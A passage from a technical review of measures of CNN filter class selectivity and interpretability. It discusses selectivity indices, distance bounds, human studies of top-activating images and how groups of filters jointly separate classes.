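A filter that rarely fires can also get a high index by chance. Suppose a filter fires at a fixed strength on 1% of all images, regardless of class, and the test set has 1,000 classes of 50 images. There will usually be at least one class in which it happens to fire on four of the 50 images. That class has a firing rate of 8%, against about 1% for the rest, so the index is 0.78 even though the filter's responses are unrelated to class.

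A low index can be equally misleading. The filter that fires on five of ten classes provides more than twice as much information as the perfect dog detector, but its index is 0.38, compared with 1 for the dog detector. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index isn't a perfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class would score low, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information and found qualitatively similar results.

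Batch normalization is a training technique that rescales each filter's responses to a standard mean and spread. In one comparison, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the filters' class selectivity but raised their mutual information. Someone who measured only selectivity might conclude that the filters had become less informative about the classes.

### An index based on the top images

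Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, use the same name, class selectivity index, for a score based only on the images that activate a filter most. They take the top N image crops, usually 100, and weight each one by its response divided by the filter's maximum response. They then find M, the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight:

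selectivity = (N − M) / (N − 1)

If all 100 crops show the same class, M is 1 and the index is 1. If every crop shows a different class, the index is 0.

The researchers set the share to 100% in their experiments, so M is the number of different classes among the crops and the weights have no effect. Suppose 81 of the crops show ladybirds and the other 19 each show a different class. M is then 20 and the index is 0.81. If the share were 80% and all the crops had the same weight, the ladybirds alone would cover it and the index would be 1.

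They tested VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, on 1.2 million ImageNet images. They report no class selectivity in the shallow layers, though they mention a filter in the second layer that was highly selective for digital clocks. In the third layer, about 5% of the filters were quite selective. In the fifth, more than half had an index above 0.6, so their top 100 crops came from about 40 classes or fewer. About 20% had top crops from fewer than 20 classes.

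If 1,000 classes are equally common, 100 random images would come from about 95 of them, so a filter with no information about class would score about 0.05. On CIFAR-10, such a filter would score at least 0.91, because the dataset has only ten classes. Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes are therefore not comparable.

The index also doesn't measure how a filter responds to the rest of a class. An average ImageNet class in this experiment has 1,200 images, so a filter can score 1 while firing on only 8% of them. Agrawal and colleagues pointed out the same problem with visually inspecting the top ten images, and using 100 images reduces it only slightly.

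But the two selectivity indices have different faults. On this dataset, filter E would fire on 120 images of its best class and on about 12,000 others, all with the same strength. Its top 100 images would be a nearly random sample of these, so the index of Rafegas and colleagues would be about 0.05, while the index based on means is 0.82. The low score describes filter E better, because the filter is of little use for detecting the class.

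### A guaranteed minimum for the separation

Means are more useful when combined with a measure of how large the individual responses are. In *DISCEDIT*, Murti and Bhattacharyya derive lower bounds on the total variation distance (TV) that hold for distributions of any shape. They call the Gaussian assumption behind an earlier pruning method unrealistic.

A filter can be scored with a witness function, a formula h that turns each response x into a number. If the average of h is different for dogs and for other images, the two response distributions must differ. The simplest witness is the response itself. But a large gap between the averages doesn't guarantee a large total variation distance (TV), because a few very strong responses can produce the gap, as they do for filter E. A lower bound on TV based on the gap therefore has to account for the size of the values.

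Write f for the distribution of the responses to dogs and g for the distribution of the rest. The gap between the averages of h is

gap = ∫ h(x) (f(x) − g(x)) dx

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, gives

gap² ≤ ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx × ∫ h(x)² |f(x) − g(x)| dx

The first integral on the right is 2 × TV. In the second, |f − g| is never larger than f + g, so the integral is at most the average of h² for dogs plus the average of h² for the rest. Rearranging gives

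TV ≥ gap² / (2 × [average of h² for dogs + average of h² for the rest])

Any witness function with finite averages gives a valid lower bound, and a well-chosen one gives a higher bound. For h(x) = x − (m₀ + m₁)/2, the response measured from the midpoint between the means, the bound becomes

TV ≥ S / (2 + S)

where S is the Fisher discriminant ratio, (m₀ − m₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²). The table compares this bound with the Gaussian estimate, 1 − Q, and the true distance.

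| Filter | Lower bound | Gaussian estimate (1 − Q) | True TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The Gaussian estimate is exact for filter A, whose responses are normal, but much too high for filters C and E. The lower bound is never too high if the means and deviations are exact, but it is well below the true value in every row. Murti and Bhattacharyya state that their bounds are not tight in general. A lower bound calculated from a few images can be too high by chance, because the means and deviations are then inexact. Murti and Bhattacharyya derive a further bound that allows for measurement error.

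When a filter gives one response per image, this version of the bound ranks filters in the same order as the Fisher ratio, because S / (2 + S) rises whenever S rises. It also gives the ratio a meaning that doesn't require the responses to follow a normal curve.

A different witness can change the ranking of the filters. One option is the squared distance of the response from the shared mean, which for filter B averages 9 for dogs and 1 for the rest. If the responses are normally distributed, the variances of these squares are 162 and 2, so S is 64 / 164 = 0.39 and the bound rises from 0 to 0.16. This witness measures the difference in spread, which the means do not reflect, but a program has to record the fourth powers of the responses to use it.

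The best possible witness is h = (f − g) / (f + g). It links the bound to an earlier score in *Confusion-based rank similarity filters for computationally-efficient machine learning on high dimensional data* (2021). That paper measures the confusion between two distributions as

confusion = ∫ f(x) g(x) / (f(x) + g(x)) dx

Confusion is 0 if the distributions don't overlap and 0.5 if they are identical. Substituting the best witness into the bound gives TV ≥ 1 − 2 × confusion. For filter C, this lower bound is 0.218, hardly better than the 0.215 from the mean and deviation. Using this witness requires knowing both distributions, in which case it is easier to calculate the total variation distance itself.

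### Is a fitted Gaussian more thorough?

The GCM keeps only four numbers per filter and class, while average precision uses the position of every image of the class in the full ranking. Xu and colleagues' claim that the GCM is more thorough is therefore hard to defend.

Two filters in the same layer can have the same means and deviations, and therefore the same GCM, but separate the classes differently. If filter C's responses were normally distributed with the same means and deviations, its AUC would be 0.77 instead of 0.69. A score based on the ranking of responses, such as the AUC, would reflect this difference.

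Fitting a normal curve helps a little when there are few images, but AUC is almost as precise even when the responses follow a normal curve. If two groups follow normal curves with equal standard deviations, the Mann–Whitney test needs only about 5% more images than the t-test, which assumes normal curves, to detect a small difference between their means.

The GCM needs less memory than AUC and average precision, which require storing and sorting the responses. However, CaffeNet's 256 fifth-layer filters and the roughly 13,000 labelled objects in PASCAL VOC's 2007 training images give only about 3.3 million responses, which fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory.

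## Do the scores agree with what people see in top-activating images?

A filter's top-activating images and its class-separation score can disagree because they describe different parts of its behaviour. The images show what the strongest responses have in common, which may be a class, part of an object, a colour or a texture. The score uses the responses to every image, but it measures only how well they separate a labelled class, not which visual feature the filter responds to.

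### How little nine images reveal

Agrawal and colleagues argue that we can't infer from ten cats at the top of a filter's ranking how the filter responds to other cats. For example, suppose 500 of the 10,000 images in a collection show dogs. A filter gives its nine strongest responses to dogs but has no preference below those nine, so the other 491 dog images are scattered at random among the remaining 9,991 images.

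The precision is 1 at each of the first nine dogs. For a later dog at rank r, it is on average

(10 + 0.049 × (r − 10)) / r

The precision is 0.14 at rank 100 and 0.06 at rank 1,000, close to the base rate of 0.05. The average precision (AP), the mean of the precision values at the ranks of all 500 dogs, is about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for a random ranking. The total variation distance is only about 0.02, because the filter responds distinctively to just nine of the 500 dogs and responds to the rest as it does to any other image.

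Filter A from the earlier sections, whose mean response is 6 to dogs and 3 to everything else, has an AP of 0.54. Its top nine images from the same collection would almost always all be dogs too, so someone who saw only those images could not tell the two filters apart.

If the filter had no preference, the chance of its top nine images all showing dogs would be about two in a trillion. The images therefore show that the filter's strongest responses are related to dogs, but not how far down the ranking this continues.

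A filter can also separate a class well without that class appearing in its top images. In an earlier example, a filter had a mean response of 6 to dogs, 20 to horses and 1 to everything else. Its top nine images would all show horses, even though a threshold of 4 detects 98% of the dogs and wrongly accepts only the horses. And if a class suppresses a filter, images of that class will appear at the bottom of the ranking, where few people look.

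Looking further down the ranking helps distinguish the two filters. At ranks 101 to 109, about seven of filter A's nine images would still show dogs, while the filter that is selective for dogs only at the very top of its ranking would usually have one or none.

### Where images and curves disagreed in CaffeNet

Xu and colleagues show the nine top-activating images next to the fitted curves for about two dozen filters. The images and curves agree for filter 142, the dog filter. For several others, seeing one changes the impression given by the other.

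Filter 216 responds to wheels. The curves show that it separates motorbikes and bicycles from other objects but is worse at separating cars. One possible reason is that a wheel takes up much of a picture of a bicycle, while many photographs of cars hardly show the wheels. The filter's top nine images don't show this difference. They include cars as well as motorbikes and bicycles, so a person would probably list all three as classes it detects.

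Xu and colleagues found filters 56, 164 and 206 while looking for filters that together separate aeroplanes from other objects. Judged by their scores alone, these three would be called aeroplane filters, but their top images show that they respond to blue or grey, the usual colours of the background behind an aeroplane. A box around an aeroplane contains a lot of sky, so the filters can separate the labelled aeroplanes without responding to any part of one, and they would probably fail on an aeroplane in a hangar.

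The images also show why two filters help to detect dining tables. Filter 16 responds to dishes and filter 180 to cups, rather than to the table itself.

Readers need the images to tell that filter 141 responds to ears, and the curves to see that cats, dogs and horses each produce their own range of responses.

The remaining cases are filters that are easy to describe but poor at separating classes. Filter 214 responds to a mesh-like texture, filter 45 to green and filter 51 to blurred backgrounds. Filter 35 responds to parallel vertical lines, and its range of responses is the same for all 20 classes. The next layer also gives it almost no weight, so Xu and colleagues call it "unused" for classification. One might expect these filters to help recognise objects after seeing only the images, or conclude that they had learned nothing after seeing only the scores. The filters for the tail, window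 and head of a car also have high individual errors, even though each responds to a recognisable part.

Some disagreement may come from how Xu and colleagues collected the data. They fitted the curves to responses inside the boxes around labelled objects, but chose the top nine images by the response to the whole image. Something outside every box can therefore put an image in the top nine without affecting the curves.

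The article's categories are also hard to use as a check because its definition of a "distinctive" shared filter changes. In the discussion of filter 141, the term means a filter that can separate the classes it responds to, but in the final summary it means one that cannot, even though filter 141 is still the example.

Xu and colleagues chose the examples themselves and don't report how often the images and the scores agree. This would have been easy to calculate, since the top images also have class labels. For each of the 256 filters, they could have checked whether the class with the lowest decision error is also the most common class among the top nine images. Without this count, we can't tell whether filters like the three sky-coloured ones are rare.

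### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* that a network trained only to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, had learned to detect objects. They had people interpret the 60 images that activated each unit most, and counted a unit as an object detector if more than 75% of its images fitted the same label.

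Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether such units would work as detectors. They recorded AlexNet's responses to the 721,536 ImageNet images it classified correctly. For each unit, they calculated the largest share of the top 60 images that belonged to a single class, instead of asking people about the images. They did this for 233 filters in the fifth convolutional layer and several thousand units in the two fully connected layers that follow.

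Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer doesn't respond to 72 of the collection's 1,241 monarch butterflies, even though its top images and score make it look like an excellent monarch detector. Monarchs appear in 59 of its top 60 images, and its class selectivity index is 0.92. But those 59 images are only 5% of the monarchs in the collection. This is an example, in a real network, of the problem that Agrawal and colleagues described.

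The unit is nevertheless a much better butterfly detector than the 5% suggests, and it would do very well on most class-separation scores. Gale and colleagues also calculated its maximum informedness, which is the share of a class that a unit detects minus its false-positive rate, at the class and threshold that make this difference largest. This equals 1 − Q at that threshold, where Q is the decision error. The butterfly unit scores 0.82, so its Q is 0.18, less than half of filter A's 0.385.

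Yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold show something other than a monarch. That figure seems slightly too high for the counts they give, but the true share can't be far below it, because only about one image in 580 shows a monarch. If the threshold accepted 92% of the monarchs and 10% of the other images, its informedness would be 0.82. But it would accept about 1,140 monarchs and 72,000 other images, so 98% of the accepted images would be false alarms.

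Gale and colleagues concluded that the network has no object detectors in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They suggest that a reasonable minimum standard might be a threshold at which a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Their conclusion depends heavily on the base rate, the share of images that show a given class. The butterfly unit would easily meet the standard if half of all images showed monarchs, but hardly any unit could meet it with 1,000 classes.

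They acknowledge that what counts as an "object detector" depends partly on how the term is defined. But the top 60 images are misleading under either definition, because they don't show how many butterflies the unit misses or how many other things activate it.

A stricter measure is the share of a class's images that a unit ranks above every image from any other class. The highest share in the network was 8%, again for monarchs. The scores were also inconsistent with one another. Of the 2,239 units tested in the second fully connected layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images from one class.

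### Comparing human labels with the scores

Gale and colleagues also ran the study that comes closest to comparing what people see with a class score. For each unit, they showed participants a panel of 100 computer-generated images designed to activate that unit strongly, rather than natural photographs. The 3,299 panels covered all 256 filters in the fifth convolutional layer, 2,048 units in the first fully connected layer and 995 output units. Five or six people looked at each panel.

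The participants said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it. They had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. When more than 80% of the participants said "yes", the researchers compared the name with both the class of the image that activated the unit most and the class with the highest selectivity index. They accepted broad matches, such as "drink" for "wine glass".

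| | Fifth convolutional layer | First fully connected layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units on which at least 80% said "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Name matched the class of the top image | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Name matched the class with the highest selectivity index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The last two rows cover only units that people labelled consistently. The network learns to use one output unit for each class, so the results for the output units show that the procedure works when a unit does represent a class.

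For the convolutional filters, the class with the highest selectivity index was never the one that people named. For example, participants saw dogs in the images for filter 183, and its most activating photograph shows a flat-coated retriever. Its index, however, is highest for "monitor". A small difference between class means can determine which class has the highest index.

However, 4.3% of 256 filters is only 11, and finding no matches among so few is compatible with a true match rate of up to about 24%. The study also didn't compare people's names for the filters with the classes that average precision or informedness would choose. It shows that one score's classes didn't match those names for a few filters, and that people rarely see objects in generated images.

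The instructions ruled out colours and textures, so recognising what the mesh filter or the green filter responds to would have counted as "no". The low share of "yes" answers therefore doesn't mean that the other filters are incomprehensible.

Gale and colleagues also checked filters that Network Dissection, the older method that uses object masks, had labelled as detectors. They examined the highest-scoring bus filter in each of three other networks. Images of buses activated these filters more strongly on average than other images did, but buses made up less than 75% of the top 60 images for all three filters. A filter's activations can therefore overlap well with the buses marked in one dataset even when many of its top-activating images show something else.

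### Can people predict a filter's response?

Other studies don't ask people to name anything. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether top images help people predict how a filter will respond to a new photograph. In the main version, the participant sees nine images that activate the filter strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs activates it more. The two photographs come from opposite ends of the filter's ranking. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

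The researchers used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and took the average of each feature map as the filter's response. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with natural images and 82% with images generated to activate the filter. Without any reference images, they were right close to 50% of the time. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with natural images and 72% with generated ones. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Filters that earlier researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

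Accuracy fell when people saw fewer images. With a single top image and no weakly activating ones, it was 73% for natural images and about 64% for generated ones.

These results show that nine top images carry usable information about a filter. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance, using new photographs from the far ends of the ranking. People could do well on this test even for the filter with nine dogs on top and no preference below them, if all the strongly activating photographs came from those few dogs.

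Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task on a larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 passed their quality checks. About 30 people saw each unit. Accuracy with natural images was around 80% for every network. Larger networks and larger training sets didn't make the units easier to understand, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet.

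They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the responses instead of the extreme end. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is around rank 100 in a collection of 10,000 images, and with generated reference images people were close to chance. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

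This is the clearest experimental support for Agrawal and colleagues' argument. People can learn what a filter's strongest responses have in common and still be unable to predict its weaker ones.

The test can underrate a filter that detects a single class, though. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with about 0.1% of the images. If a filter detected one class perfectly, the photograph at the 99th percentile would show something else, and the top images would be no guide to it. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder task on the grounds that the distribution of a unit's responses has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so photographs at the 99th percentile should belong to the same regime as the top ones. But a second peak containing only 0.1% of the images would be easy to miss in a histogram. The drop in accuracy is better evidence about filters that respond to broad groups of images,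 such as all dogs, which make up more than a tenth of ImageNet's classes.

### A score for interpretability without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel presented an automated substitute at a workshop in March 2024, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, is the fuller conference version.

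Their machine interpretability score uses the same task but replaces the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, it calculates the mean similarity s(q, E⁺) to the strongly activating reference images and s(q, E⁻) to the weakly activating ones. The difference between the two shows which group the photograph resembles more:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

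The task is easy if this difference is much larger for the strongly activating photograph, q⁺, than for the weakly activating one, q⁻. The method turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]))

The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The constant α sets how quickly p rises with the gap, and the researchers fitted it to 5% of the units that people had already rated.

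Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a mean similarity of 0.6 to the first group and 0.3 to the second, and the weakly activating one has 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.2, so the gap between them is 0.5. The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying the gap by 0.16 cannot give a p above 0.65, because similarities lie between −1 and 1, yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. If the program divides by 0.16 instead, p is 0.96 in this example.

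The score agrees well with people. Its correlation with human accuracy on the rated units is 0.80, and even a perfect score would reach just 0.82, because each human result is an average of only about 30 answers. The score also predicted human accuracy on new units. In a further experiment, 236 people were tested on the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of the untested units of GoogLeNet and of ResNet-50. The high-scoring units were easier for people than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring units were harder. The correlation between the scores and human accuracy was 0.85.

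The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have units with lower interpretability scores.

The method avoids the workload that led Xu and colleagues to look for a numerical score, and it doesn't need class labels. But unlike the Gaussian confusion measure, it gives a filter a high score if its top images look alike and differ from its bottom images, whatever they show, so a mesh filter could score very well. Like the easy version of the human task, it also misses how a filter responds to images in the middle of the ranking, because it uses photographs from the ends.

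### Newer studies

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They repeated it with two of the networks from the 2023 study but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have had to guess, and been right about 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches).

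The participants could still see the weakly activating images, so they could answer correctly by rejecting the photograph that resembled those, without understanding what activates the unit. This advantage also differs between networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 appear easier to interpret. But ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is 27 points above, so the order reverses.

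Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. In the first, people saw a feature's top nine images with the active areas marked, and a generated image, then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. In the second, they described the feature in their own words. The study covers six vision transformers and about 13,400 answers from 377 people. The researchers extracted the features with sparse autoencoders instead of using single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's responses as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time.

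A transformer trained on class labels had a median score of 86 on the clicking task, where chance is 50. Four transformers of the same base size that learned from captions or unlabelled images had medians between 71 and 79.7. Training on class labels may have made the first network's features easier to understand, but the networks also differ in their training data and methods. Comparing whole networks also doesn't show that the features that separate classes best are the ones people understand.

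People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions. Anyone who relies on their own reading of top images, including researchers who use them to validate a score, could be similarly overconfident.

The description task is also limited, because a program scored each description by how well it matched crops from the same nine top images the person had seen. A description can fit those nine perfectly and still be wrong about images lower in the ranking.

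Other recent work also evaluates pictures of features instead of class separation. In a pilot study in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated sets of four generated images for each of 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them. All six raters preferred the paper's own method. Such ratings measure whether a set of images has a clear common theme, but not whether the theme predicts how the feature responds to ordinary photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a wider move from human inspection to automated pipelines that discover, explain and test features.

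### Being understandable is not the same as separating classes

A filter can be easy for people to understand without separating any labelled class, as CaffeNet's mesh and green filters show. Conversely, a filter that fires on five unrelated classes out of ten provides more information about the class than a perfect dog detector, but its top images might look like a random mixture. Colin and colleagues make a similar distinction when they criticise Network Dissection for treating a match with a labelled concept as interpretability.

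None of these studies, and possibly no published study, measured the correlation between a filter's class-separation score and how well people understand the filter. Gale and colleagues' comparison of names is the closest, but it covers only 11 convolutional filters and tests whether two labels match, not whether two scores correlate.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also expected people to find a unit easier to interpret if it responded to few images, or if its response was concentrated in one part of the feature map. They found no reliable relation between either property and human accuracy, but Colin and colleagues found that networks with more localised features were easier to interpret. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units and Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six networks. Neither property measures class separation.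 For example, a filter that responds to few images may still respond to a mixture of classes.

The missing correlation would be easy to calculate, because Zimmermann and colleagues published their human results for all 767 units and ImageNet has class labels. A researcher could run the labelled images through the nine networks, calculate AUC or the decision error for each unit's best class, and compare the results with human accuracy within each network. They would need to choose the best class on one half of the images and score it on the other, because the best of 1,000 classes can look good by chance. With 767 units, even a correlation as weak as 0.1 would be statistically significant.

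## What does a single-filter score miss when filters work together?

A class-separation score rates each filter as if it worked alone, but the next layer adds up the weighted responses of many filters. Filters that separate a class poorly individually can separate it well together, and a second high-scoring filter may add nothing to the first. Researchers call a representation a distributed code when a group of filters identifies a class but no single filter does.

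### Two weak filters and two strong ones

Suppose a wheel filter and a window filter each fire on 90% of cars and 40% of other images, since bicycles have wheels and houses have windows. Each filter alone has a total variation distance of 0.50 for cars. But few images without a car contain both features, so the two filters together can separate cars better than either does alone.

| | Cars | Other images |
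|---|---|---|
| Both filters fire | 81% | 2% |
| Only the wheel filter fires | 9% | 38% |
| Only the window filter fires | 9% | 38% |
| Neither fires | 1% | 22% |

If we call an image a car only when both filters fire, we miss 19% of the cars and accept 2% of the other images. The total variation distance for the pair is therefore 0.79.

Two other filters might both fire on the same 90% of cars and the same 10% of other images. Each has a distance of 0.80, far above that of the wheel or window filter alone. But the second filter only repeats the first, so the distance for the pair is still 0.80, hardly better than for the wheel and window filters together. Another filter might fire only on the remaining 10% of cars, perhaps those seen from behind. Its own distance is just 0.10, so it would rank last, yet adding it to one of the strong filters raises the distance to 0.90.

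If responses follow normal curves, one formula covers both cases. Suppose two filters each have group means d standard deviations apart, with the same deviation in both groups. Within each group, the two filters' responses have a correlation of ρ. Adding the responses doubles the gap between the means, while the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(2 + 2ρ). The gap for the sum, in units of its own deviation, is

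D = d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

and the total variation distance for the pair is 2Φ(D/2) − 1. The table uses d = 1.

| Correlation between the filters | Distance for each filter | Distance for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −0.8 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The single-filter scores are the same in every row, so they don't distinguish a nearly useless pair from a very good one. Weak evidence also adds up over many filters. If n uncorrelated filters each have distance d, their combined distance D is d√n, so 30 filters with a distance of 0.20 each reach about 1.10 together.

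A filter with a score of zero can still help another filter separate classes. Suppose filter F's response rises with the brightness of the image and is 2 higher if there is a dog. Variation in brightness gives the response a standard deviation of 2, so F's distance for dogs is 0.38. Filter G responds to brightness in the same way, but its response doesn't change if there is a dog, so its distance is 0. Subtracting G's response from F's leaves 2 for every dog and 0 for everything else, which separates dogs perfectly. The next layer can do this subtraction by giving G a negative weight.

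### How many filters does a class need?

Agrawal and colleagues tested how widely information about each class is spread across filters in a network with the same design as CaffeNet. They used the 256 filters of the fifth convolutional layer and the labelled objects in PASCAL VOC 2007. For each class, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that multiplies each filter's response by a weight and adds up the results. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, then trained a new SVM on each of 17 subsets, from the top filter alone to all 256. For each class, they recorded how many filters it took to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision (AP) achieved with all 256.

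The table shows some results from before the researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further) on PASCAL VOC. Its 90% figures are from after fine-tuning.

| Class | Filters for 50% | Filters for 90% | Filters for 90% after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 | 35 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Dining table | 15 | 80 | 80 |
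| Cow | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues say most classes need around 30 to 40 filters. That is slightly low for the network before fine-tuning, when 12 of the 20 classes needed at least 40 filters and only person, cat and TV monitor needed fewer than 30. After fine-tuning, the median fell from 40 to 35. The larger counts are rough because the researchers tried no subset sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100, so a count of 80 means only that 50 filters weren't enough.

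For a few classes, one or two filters are enough to reach half of the full AP, which fits the grandmother-like filters that the same study found for person and cat. But one filter is enough for "person" partly because people are so common in the dataset. A filter that responds at random already has an AP of more than 0.33 for this class, and half of the full AP is at most 0.5.

Ranking filters by weight may also overstate how many a class needs. An SVM tends to split the weight between two filters that provide the same information, so both may enter a subset when one would be enough. A filter with a small output needs a larger weight to have the same influence, which can move it up the ranking. A different set of 20 filters might therefore do as well as the 30 or 40 chosen this way.

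Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 highest-ranked filters for each pair of classes. They report little overlap, except that related classes were more likely to share filters, and take this as further evidence of a distributed code. For comparison, two random lists of 50 would share about 20% of their filters. Low overlap is weak evidence on its own, because classes with their own grandmother-cell filters wouldn't overlap either. The large number of filters per class is stronger evidence.

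Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the test from 20 classes to 1,189 concepts, including colours, materials, object parts and scenes. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has only 256 filters, which suggests that filters must work together to represent all these concepts. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter and compared the weighted combination with the best single filter. In the fifth layer, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts when the task was to tell whether an image contained the concept, and for 75.7% when the task was to mark the concept's pixels. Most of the exceptions in the first task had 20 training examples or fewer, so the combination had probably overfitted.

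Some filters also serve several concepts, such as one that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Single-filter scores were still informative. For 82% of the concepts with marked pixels, a filter's own score in the fifth layer correlated significantly with its weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. The method only adds up weighted responses, so it can miss concepts that depend on a more complicated combination.

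### The cluster purity measure

The Gaussian confusion measure (GCM) rates one filter at a time, so Xu and colleagues added a second score for groups, the cluster purity measure (CPM). With n filters, each labelled object has n responses, which one can plot as a point in n dimensions. The method takes the highest response of each filter and combines these maxima into one reference point, P. It then finds the K objects whose points lie closest to P and calculates the share that belong to the target class:

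CPM = N_c / K

Here N_c is the number of objects of class c among the K nearest. Xu and colleagues set K to 200 and say only that they chose it empirically. Unlike the subset test, the measure doesn't require training a new classifier for each group.

The main example is a group of three CaffeNet filters for cars. Filter 188 responds to the tail of a car, filter 212 to the window and filter 172 to the head, and each confuses cars with other classes such as birds and buses.

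| Filters | CPM for "car" | Cars among the 200 nearest objects |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | 0.54 | 108 |
| 188 and 212 | 0.86 | 172 |
| 188, 212 and 172 | 0.90 | 180 |

A caption elsewhere in the article gives 0.87 for the pair. With either figure, the second filter removes most of the errors among the nearest 200, and the third adds little. One would expect this from filters that respond to different parts of a car and make different mistakes.

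Other groups score lower. A group for dining tables, with filters for dishes, cups and an elliptical outline, scores 0.36. The three filters that respond to the blue or grey background of aeroplanes score 0.61, so a group can score high without responding to the object itself.

### Testing the purity measure

For a single filter, the objects closest to P are those with the highest responses, so the CPM is the precision among the top 200. This is one point on the precision-recall curve that Agrawal and colleagues plotted. Like the top-activating images, the CPM doesn't show how the filter responds to the rest of a large class.

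The score also depends on the size of the class. Filter A from the earlier sections has a mean response of 6 to dogs and 3 to everything else, with deviations of 2 and 1.5. In a collection of 10,000 objects, its CPM is about 0.23 if 100 are dogs, 0.80 if 500 are dogs and almost exactly 1 if 3,000 are dogs. With only 100 dogs, even a perfect filter couldn't score above 0.5, because at least half of the 200 nearest objects would not be dogs. The scores for "car" and "dining table" are therefore hard to compare unless the classes are about the same size.

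Changing K has a similar effect. With 500 dogs, filter A scores 0.98 for the nearest 50 objects, 0.80 for the nearest 200 and 0.51 for the nearest 500. Setting K to the number of objects in the class would let a perfect filter score 1 for every class, but it would still be harder to score well on rare classes.

The reference point is also a problem because one extreme response can move it. Suppose the highest response of each of two filters is 10, so P is (10, 10). A car with responses of 7.5 and 9 is 2.7 away from P, while a bird with responses of 8 and 2 is 8.2 away. If a single unusual object gives the first filter a response of 100, P moves to (100, 10). The bird is now slightly closer than the car, because the distance depends almost entirely on the first filter. Multiplying one filter's output by 10 has much the same effect, so the CPM, like the GCM, depends on the arbitrary scale of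 the filters.

Xu and colleagues argue that a group of part detectors is more robust than a single filter when something hides part of the object. That is plausible for the network, but the CPM doesn't measure this robustness and can even penalise it. With three filters and P at (10, 10, 10), a car with its tail hidden might have responses of 0, 9 and 9, at a distance of 10.1 from P. A bus with a moderate response of 5 from every filter is only 8.7 from P and would count as the better match.

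Xu and colleagues apply the CPM to groups of filters that already rank well for the class by GCM. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, since all 256 filters would form 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three. But it would exclude the brightness filter G, which is useful only in combination. Even if G were in the group, the group's score wouldn't reflect G's value, because the CPM gives higher scores when all filters respond strongly, and G's response has to be subtracted.

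### Wider networks, not deeper ones

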